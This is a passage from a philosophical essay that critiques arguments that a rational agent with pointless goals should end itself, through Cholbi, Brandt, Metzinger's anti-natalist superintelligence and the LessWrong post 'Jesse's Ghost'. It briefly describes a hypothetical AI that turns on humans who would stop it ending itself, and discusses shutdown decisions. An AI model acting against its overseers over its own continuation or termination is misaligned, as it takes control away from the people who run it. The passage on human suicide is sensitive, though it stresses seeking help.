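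Cholbi takes his own account of meaning from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who distinguishes four ways people spend their time. They do things they value for their own sake, such as playing music or bringing up children. They also do things as a means to those activities, such as commuting to work, and they obey rules and are polite. The rest is filler, such as doodling while waiting for a bus. On Calhoun's account, a life is meaningful to the extent that a person spends it on things that, in their own best judgement, they have reason to value for their own sake.

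Time is a resource that every pursuit uses, so Cholbi thinks of continuing to live as investing in one's future. The prospect of spending time on things one values is a reason to make that investment, and he argues that the lack of any such prospect could be a reason against it. But the person would have to be justified in believing that living longer will bring no further meaning at all. A dull or painful stretch of life doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a life that has seemed pointless so far.

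According to Calhoun, people's interest in the future depends on believing that their actions can achieve something, being reasonably confident that no disaster will overwhelm them and, most importantly, finding some goals worth pursuing. Losing any of these can be deeply demoralising. Cholbi stresses that people are resourceful in finding new goals. He cites Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps and observed that some prisoners found modest goals for the future even there.

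Cholbi thinks these reasons differ from reasons of well-being, or at least form a separate class among them. For example, a person with a painful illness may want to go on living to make amends for a past wrong, even if living longer will bring more suffering than comfort. Cholbi admits he has no decisive argument against counting making amends as part of the person's well-being.

His claims are narrower than his chapter's title might suggest. He discusses whether such a choice could be rational and leaves aside whether it would be morally right. He is confident about the logical conditions he sets out, but he does not claim that anyone can reliably tell when they hold in a real case. People can be wrong about which ends they will come to value, whether those ends would make the future worthwhile, and how much time they have.

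Cholbi's argument also gives little support to the idealised argument from pointlessness. He describes someone who can still reason and choose, finds no use for these powers, and suffers a profound sense of loss. She therefore still cares about having a use for them. An agent for which nothing was better or worse than anything else would have nothing to lose, so it would lack the reason Cholbi describes.

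### Interests and prospects

Hume's essay on suicide, published in 1783 and reprinted in *Four Essays* (2006), is a well-known defence of the view that suicide isn't always wrong. In it, Hume says that a man's life has no more importance to the universe than an oyster's. He is answering people who say that human life is too important for humans to decide its length, and he doesn't treat unimportance to the universe as a reason to die. When he discusses what could make life not worth continuing, he mentions age, sickness and misfortune, all of which concern how a life is going for the person living it.

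The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the final decision to end one's life is often impulsive, and that the impulse often passes by itself. This is evidence against another of Hume's claims, that nobody had ever thrown away a life worth keeping. He was confident of this because he thought the natural fear of death was too strong for small motives to overcome.

Some philosophers have doubted that choosing to die could ever be rational, because nobody can compare being alive with being dead. Most now think this comparison is unnecessary. Richard Brandt proposed in 1975 that the person should compare a shorter life with the longer lives they might otherwise have. The rational choice is the one they would make if they used all the available information as well as possible and took all their desires into account, including those they can't feel at the moment.

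Later accounts add conditions on the quality of the person's thinking and on the person's interests. Glenn Graber requires a reasonable appraisal that considers the values the person will probably have in the future as well as their present ones. Margaret Battin requires sound reasoning, a realistic view of the world and adequate information. She also requires that death would avoid future harms and fit the person's most fundamental interests and commitments.

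Cosmic pointlessness has no role in any of these accounts, and Brandt's comparison shows why. If human life has no significance for the universe, that is equally true of a short life and a long one, so it is no reason to prefer either. The two lives can still differ in what they contain for the person and for other people.

### How a person differs from the idealised agent

The agent in the argument for self-termination is right about its goals by stipulation, but a person who thinks that nothing is worth doing may be wrong. Depression can directly cause this thought. As Brandt observed, it makes people worse at estimating probabilities and fixes their attention on present suffering at the expense of possible future goods. It can also make them feel unwanted or believe that they are a burden to others. Some studies have found symptoms of depression in more than 90 per cent of people who died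 by suicide. Most people with depression never attempt it, however, and having a mental illness doesn't make someone incapable of reasoning. Still, feeling sure that nothing is worth doing is poor evidence that it's true, because a mood can cause that feeling even when the belief is false.

The idealised agent is also alone unless the example includes others. People have families, friends and colleagues, and a death by suicide can leave them with an especially difficult grief that may include guilt, anger and loneliness. Some may also have depended on the person for money or care. These effects don't depend on whether life has a cosmic meaning. Someone who is sure that it has none can still care what happens to a sister or a friend, which is enough to show that not all of that person's goals are pointless.

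People who feel that life is pointless often feel differently later, sometimes within hours, whereas an idealised agent that has reached step 2 will never have reason to revise its judgement. Many people are ambivalent even at the worst moments and hope that somebody will intervene. The case for waiting before an irreversible act is therefore much stronger for a person than for such an agent. Many philosophers use the same reasoning to justify others in intervening to prevent a suicide. Anyone having these thoughts can tell a friend, a doctor or a crisis line now, without first settling whether life has a meaning.

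## Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Critics say that the argument for self-termination begs the question in three ways. First, the word "waste" in steps 4 and 5 presupposes that there is something worth saving. Second, step 6 assumes that stopping is better than going on, although the earlier steps suggest only that going on is worth nothing. Third, the agent needs some standard to judge its goals pointless in step 2, and that standard looks like a goal that still has a point. Each complaint has some merit, but only part of what is wrong with the argument is question-begging.

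According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, an argument can beg the question by repeating its conclusion in different words. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave the example of someone who argues that unlimited free speech is good for the state because it benefits the community when everyone can say what they like. An argument can also beg the question by using a loaded word. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but some people deny that capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder has assumed what is in dispute.

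The conclusions of both arguments follow from their premises, but the premises give a doubter no reason to change their mind. Equivocation, a shift in the meaning of a word, is a different fault. The encyclopedia's example is that the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means "finish" in one premise and "purpose" in the other, and once we separate the two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow. A conclusion can also fail to follow when no word is ambiguous, because the argument lacks a premise it needs.

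### Is anything wasted?

The word "waste", like "murder", already implies that the act is unjustified. Nearly everyone agrees that a rational agent avoids waste, but it is an open question whether a machine with pointless goals wastes electricity by running.

Physics can't settle whether one process is more efficient than another. In his Econlib article on efficiency, the economist Paul Heyne points out that every process is perfectly efficient in strictly physical terms, because as much energy comes out as goes in. An engineer who calls one machine more efficient than another counts only the useful work, and "useful" is a value judgement. According to Auburn University's explanation of the term, engineers can use it in a purely technical sense, but efficiency in the economist's sense always raises the question of who the value is for.

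Heyne measures economic efficiency by comparing the value of the ends with the value of the means. If the coffee robot uses electricity worth 2 to make coffee worth 10, the ratio is 5. If the coffee is worth nothing, the ratio is 0 and the robot is wasting electricity, but this assumes that the electricity is still worth 2. If nothing is worth anything, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the robot is neither efficient nor wasteful.

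A defender could mean either of two things by "waste". If waste means giving up a better use, step 5 is very plausible, but step 4 is false for an agent that has no better use for its energy. If waste means spending resources without achieving anything of value, step 4 is true by definition. Step 5 then means that a rational agent never spends resources without achieving anything of value. Applied to an agent whose goals are all pointless, this is the claim that it shouldn't keep running, which the argument was supposed to prove.

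The argument begs the question if "waste" means "achieving nothing of value" in both step 4 and step 5, and it equivocates if the meaning changes between them. Equivocation probably explains more of its appeal. Most people accept step 4 because the work achieves nothing, and accept step 5 because they are thinking of resources that somebody could have used for something else.

### Zero is not less than zero

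If the agent's goals are pointless, both going on and stopping achieve nothing. An argument that the agent would do better to stop because going on achieves nothing therefore assumes that stopping is better, even if it doesn't use the word "waste". The same reasoning would equally support going on, because stopping achieves nothing.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises, even if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. The argument needs a further premise, that stopping has positive value. Adding it makes the argument valid, but if the defender has no independent support for it, the argument begs the question. Critics may disagree about what to call the fault because some read only the stated premises and find a gap, while others charitably add the missing premise and find that the argument assumes its conclusion.

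The same gap appears in a more technical debate about why people should intend the means to their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) sets out an argument with a premise called Effectiveness: if the evidence shows that you won't achieve an end, you have no reason to intend it, because intending it is pointless. This doesn't give you a reason *not* to intend it, so the argument also needs a premise called Cost, which is that there is some reason against intending the end. The argument for self-termination has a counterpart to Effectiveness, but it also needs a counterpart to Cost.

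Yudkowsky overlooked this gap in 1998 when he told Samael that preventing the shutdown would take "the deliberate imposition of illogic". If going on and stopping are equally good, an AI that goes on makes no logical mistake. A programmer who made it go on would be breaking a tie, which somebody or something has to do anyway.

### Pointless by what standard?

The complaint about "pointless" depends on where reasons come from. On what the encyclopedia calls a desire-based theory, agents have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires for things in themselves. On a value-based theory, their reasons depend on what is valuable regardless of what they desire. The encyclopedia's example is a madman who wants nuclear war above all and knows which button would start one. He ought to press it on a desire-based theory, but presumably ought not to on a value-based one.

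In step 1, an agent's reasons come from its final goals, which sounds like a desire-based theory. In step 2, those goals are dismissed because they have no value, which would matter on a value-based theory. But if reasons come from desires, a paperclip maker still has reason to make paperclips after learning that they have no independent value. If reasons come from independent value and there isn't any, it has no reason to make paperclips or to switch itself off.

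The argument appears to involve an equivocation on "pointless". In the premise that all of the agent's goals are pointless, the word means "without independent value". In the inference that the agent would give them up, it means something closer to "no longer worth pursuing by the agent's own standards". An agent might easily accept the judgement in one sense and not in the other.

It seems too strong to say, as critics sometimes do, that the agent must always keep at least one goal, the standard by which it judged the others. An agent's only final goal could be to do whatever is worthwhile. If it became certain that nothing is worthwhile, it would have judged that goal by the goal's own standard and found that it can't be achieved. This judgement relies on no other goal, so a defender of the argument can reach step 2 without contradiction. The defender still can't reach step 6, because by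 the same standard it isn't worthwhile for the agent to switch itself off either.

### Avoiding waste as a rule of rationality

A defender could reply that the ban on waste is a rule of rationality, not a value. Someone who believes both that the kettle is on and that it is off is being irrational, whether or not they value consistency. Using energy for nothing may be irrational in the same way, even for an agent that doesn't care about energy.

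This is probably the best reply, because philosophers recognise rules of this kind. Somebody seems incoherent, whatever their end is, if they intend the end, believe that they will achieve it only if they intend a certain means, and don't intend the means. But many philosophers read the rule as forbidding only this combination of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief that links them. Suppose the ghost-pleasing robot believes that it can please the ghosts only if it intends to light candles, but doesn't intend to light any. It can form that intention, drop the goal of pleasing the ghosts, or stop believing that the goal requires the intention.

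The rule therefore lets an agent drop its pointless goals. Once the agent has no goals left, the rule forbids nothing, so a robot that stays on without any goals complies just as well as one that has switched itself off.

The defender needs a rule against unnecessary effort. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how such a rule might work. A doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. A second drug would first neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third drug that relieves the pain equally well. The doctor seems to have no reason to give the second drug, since even the slightest drawback would make giving it a mistake.

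But giving the second drug is a mistake only because it involves a little expense, risk or trouble. If it involved none, the doctor would have no reason either to give it or to withhold it. A defender could insist that rationality forbids superfluous acts even then. Under that rule, an agent with pointless goals should stop doing things, but it also shouldn't issue a shutdown command, because that act is superfluous too if nothing depends on whether the agent is running. The reply therefore supports inaction at most.

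### Needing no reason to stop

A defender could also say that the agent doesn't need a reason to stop, because having no reason to continue is enough. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger takes roughly this view in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). He writes that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or even if it saw "an absence of positive reasons for continuing its own existence". In his view, it would lack the bias in favour of existing that holds humans back.

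According to Step 1, a rational agent acts only for reasons, and switching itself off is an action. The defender may be right that nothing would hold the agent back, but it would still need a reason to switch itself off. The defender can't require a reason for continuing but not for stopping.

The reply works better for an agent that has to choose each thing it does, but even that agent may just stand idle, like one of the cleaning robots, and might never consider the question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Will, and Existence*, schopenhauer1 (2018) described an AI with complete information and no needs or goals. A user called Akanthinos answered that this was more like a library than an intelligence, and another user, Relativist, argued that goals always drive deliberation. schopenhauer1 thought they were generalising too quickly from human minds. Relativist's claim may well not hold for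 every possible mind, but an AI that never deliberates can't conclude that it ought to switch itself off.

### Adding the premise that effort is bad

A defender who accepts these criticisms can repair the argument by adding a premise that makes going on worse than stopping. The simplest such premise is that effort is bad in itself. If the agent's other goals are worth nothing and stopping takes less effort than going on, the agent should stop. The repaired argument is valid, and the agent that subtracted points for effort over ten steps had this reason to shut down.

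The table shows what the new premise adds. Each entry is the value of going on, and stopping is always worth 0. One column is for an agent whose goals are worth 10, and another is for an agent whose goals are worth nothing.

| How bad running is in itself | Goals worth 10 | Goals worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Not bad (0) | 10, so go on | 0, so the options tie |
| Slightly bad (−3) | 7, so go on | −3, so stop |
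| Very bad (−12) | −2, so stop | −12, so stop |

The agent's only reason to stop is that running is bad, so if running isn't bad, it has no reason to stop, however pointless its goals are. If running is very bad, it should stop even if its goals have a point. Pointlessness changes the decision only when running is slightly bad, because it removes a reason to continue that would otherwise have outweighed the badness.

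It's also hard to see why effort should be bad in itself for every rational agent. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Jonathan Way's explanation of what is wrong with intending an end without intending the means, which is that it wastes psychological resources, such as the attention people spend on monitoring their progress. This makes sense for people, who can use their attention for something else, but it doesn't show that spending attention would be bad for an agent with nothing else to attend to. Many people dislike effort anyway, but other rational agents might not.

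A defender can stipulate that the agent dislikes effort, but saving effort is then a final goal, as in the ten-step example, and step 2 has to exempt it.

### Adding a default of inaction

Another possible premise is that an agent with no reason to prefer any option ought to do nothing. Unlike a dislike of effort, this doesn't obviously give the agent a goal. It might be a rule about ties, like the rule in some committees that a tied vote changes nothing.

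The rule doesn't lead to self-termination, though, because an agent that does nothing leaves itself switched on. To get self-termination, the defender has to change the rule to favour the least active *state*, which an agent that is on must act to reach. The changed rule makes self-termination the right choice whenever everything else ties.

A rational agent would need a reason to accept a default in favour of being off. Other defaults usually have a justification. For example, courts acquit defendants when the evidence falls short because most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An agent for which nothing is better or worse than anything else can't justify a default in this way. Even if it could, a default against irreversible steps seems at least as reasonable as one in favour of being off.

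Metzinger observes that when people are uncertain, they almost always treat staying alive as the default, and he thinks this can conflict with rationality. Even if he's right, rejecting that default doesn't establish the opposite one, and may leave the agent with no default. A defender of the argument who says being off is the better state to end up in has made a value judgement after all.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

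The most ambitious way to repair the argument is to claim that existing is worse than not existing. Metzinger's thought experiment is a well-developed version of this idea, though it concerns humans and other conscious beings more than machines. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence, at least as a human being, has negative value. Metzinger stresses that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and do not want anyone killed.

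He imagines a superintelligence that knows more than humans do about everything, including ethics. It is benevolent and respects the values that people gave it, among them the value of making all sentient beings happy. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they realise, and their lives almost never reach a positive or even a neutral balance.
2. Suffering is not just the opposite of happiness. It is more urgent, and it involves losing control and coherence of the self. Human values therefore imply that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.
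3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. So it is in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

In Metzinger's story, humans can't accept this conclusion because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive. He presents the scenario as a tool for thinking about ethics and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He also says the claim about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people might be able to make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the superintelligence's help.

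The conclusion depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If they count equally, the life is worth +20, which is better than the 0 of not existing. If suffering counts double, the life is worth 60 − 80 = −20. The life is worth exactly 0 if suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness. The superintelligence cannot work out which weight is correct by measuring how people feel.

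Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, similarly objects that the whole setup is "underdetermined and thus begging the question". He doubts that there is a single correct way to teach ethics to an AI. If its builders had it infer people's values from their choices, it would treat their wish to go on living as one of their values, and so would never conclude that they were biased. If the builders had it work out what people would want if better informed and more consistent, the builders would have to choose among many ways of resolving people's inconsistencies, only some of which might lead to anti-natalism.

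Gloor is sympathetic to the idea of an existence bias and to giving suffering priority, so he isn't just defending the usual view. His diagnosis also fits the distinction between an incomplete argument and a circular one. Metzinger's argument is incomplete because his description of a benevolent AI leaves open what it would conclude. It would become circular if the AI's builders filled in the details so that it reached anti-natalism. This doesn't refute Metzinger's modest claim that the scenario is conceivable, but it does mean that a superintelligence's endorsement would be weak evidence for anti-natalism unless we already trusted the values its builders had chosen.

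Gloor also objects that the scenario considers only how lives feel. People have goals and find meaning in things, and they may value these more than comfort. A parent might go through years of broken sleep and worry, with more bad hours than good, and still be right to think that raising the child was worth it.

### Jesse's Ghost

*Jesse's Ghost*, a post on LessWrong, applies a cruder version of the idea to machines. It warns that an advanced AI that encountered the claim that non-existence is preferable to existence might accept it and end itself, which would be a disaster for a civilisation that relied on AI to run its infrastructure. The post also considers an AI that affirms existence, one that becomes paralysed by the question, and one that turns on humans because they would stop it from ending itself.

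The central premise is that all existence contains some suffering and non-existence contains none. The post infers that non-existence has a value of zero and existence a negative value. This doesn't follow, because it counts only the suffering, and a life can also contain a great deal that is good. A life with 5 units of enjoyment and 2 of suffering is worth +3. If the argument counted only happiness instead, it would prove that most lives have a positive value, because most lives contain some happiness and non-existence contains none.

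Two further premises are supposed to support the argument. One is that evolution has biased humans towards existence, so nobody can trust their arguments for it. But people can be biased towards something that is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about industrialists' studies of their own pollution, which might be self-serving and still be sound. Metzinger's existence bias could explain why people would reject the superintelligence's conclusion even if it were true, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is true.

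The remaining premise is that humans often choose non-existence despite their bias, and the post's examples range from suicide to war and factory farming. These examples have very little to do with the value of existing. Armies kill people to win wars, and farmers breed the animals they slaughter, so far more animals exist than would without farming. A person in a suicidal crisis is in acute distress that often passes, and hasn't calmly assessed existence in general. The post also can't easily claim both that humans can't judge existence objectively and that their choices are overwhelming evidence about it.

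According to the post, better alignment would make the danger worse, because an AI that cared more about preventing harm would be more likely to conclude that existence is harmful. That would be a fair worry about an AI that cared only about preventing harm. But most people also value friendship, discovery and pleasure, and an AI that shared their values would take those into account too.

### From other beings' suffering to the agent's own existence

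Even if existence were bad for every creature that suffers, this wouldn't give a machine that feels nothing a reason to end itself. Neither its existence nor its non-existence would contain suffering, so both would be worth zero on the scale that *Jesse's Ghost* uses. The post avoids this result only by asserting that all existence involves suffering, which would have to apply to rocks too.

Metzinger is more careful. He has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might greatly increase suffering. But he leaves open whether someone could build a self-conscious AI that reliably doesn't suffer, and suggests that the superintelligence might already have solved this problem for itself. If it had, its case for anti-natalism wouldn't apply to its own existence.

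The superintelligence's concern for others would probably give it a reason to stay on. Metzinger notes that wild animals would continue to suffer even if every human being reached a state of enlightenment. Suppose there would be 100 units of animal suffering if the superintelligence switched itself off and 40 if it stayed on to help. An agent that wanted to minimise suffering would stay on. It would have a reason to end itself if running caused more suffering than it prevented, just as the robot in the seed vault had a reason to stop warming the seeds. If the superintelligence itself suffered, it could prevent that by ending its existence, but redesigning itself so that it no longer suffered might be better.

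A defender could stipulate a machine that suffers at every moment, can't be redesigned and can't help anybody. It would be much like a reward-driven agent whose every reward is negative. If suffering is bad, it follows that the machine should end itself. This argument is valid, but it relies on the badness of the suffering and doesn't require the machine to think its goals are pointless. The machine could think mathematics was supremely worthwhile and still have this reason to end itself, if its suffering was bad enough to outweigh all the mathematics it could ever do.

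Metzinger's scenario separates the two ideas especially clearly because he denies that there are objective facts about what people ought to do. The superintelligence has discovered no value in the universe beyond what conscious beings want and feel, and many people would say that everything in such a world is ultimately pointless. The superintelligence keeps working anyway because it cares about suffering. If it stopped caring about suffering, it would have no reason to persuade anyone not to have children or to switch itself off.
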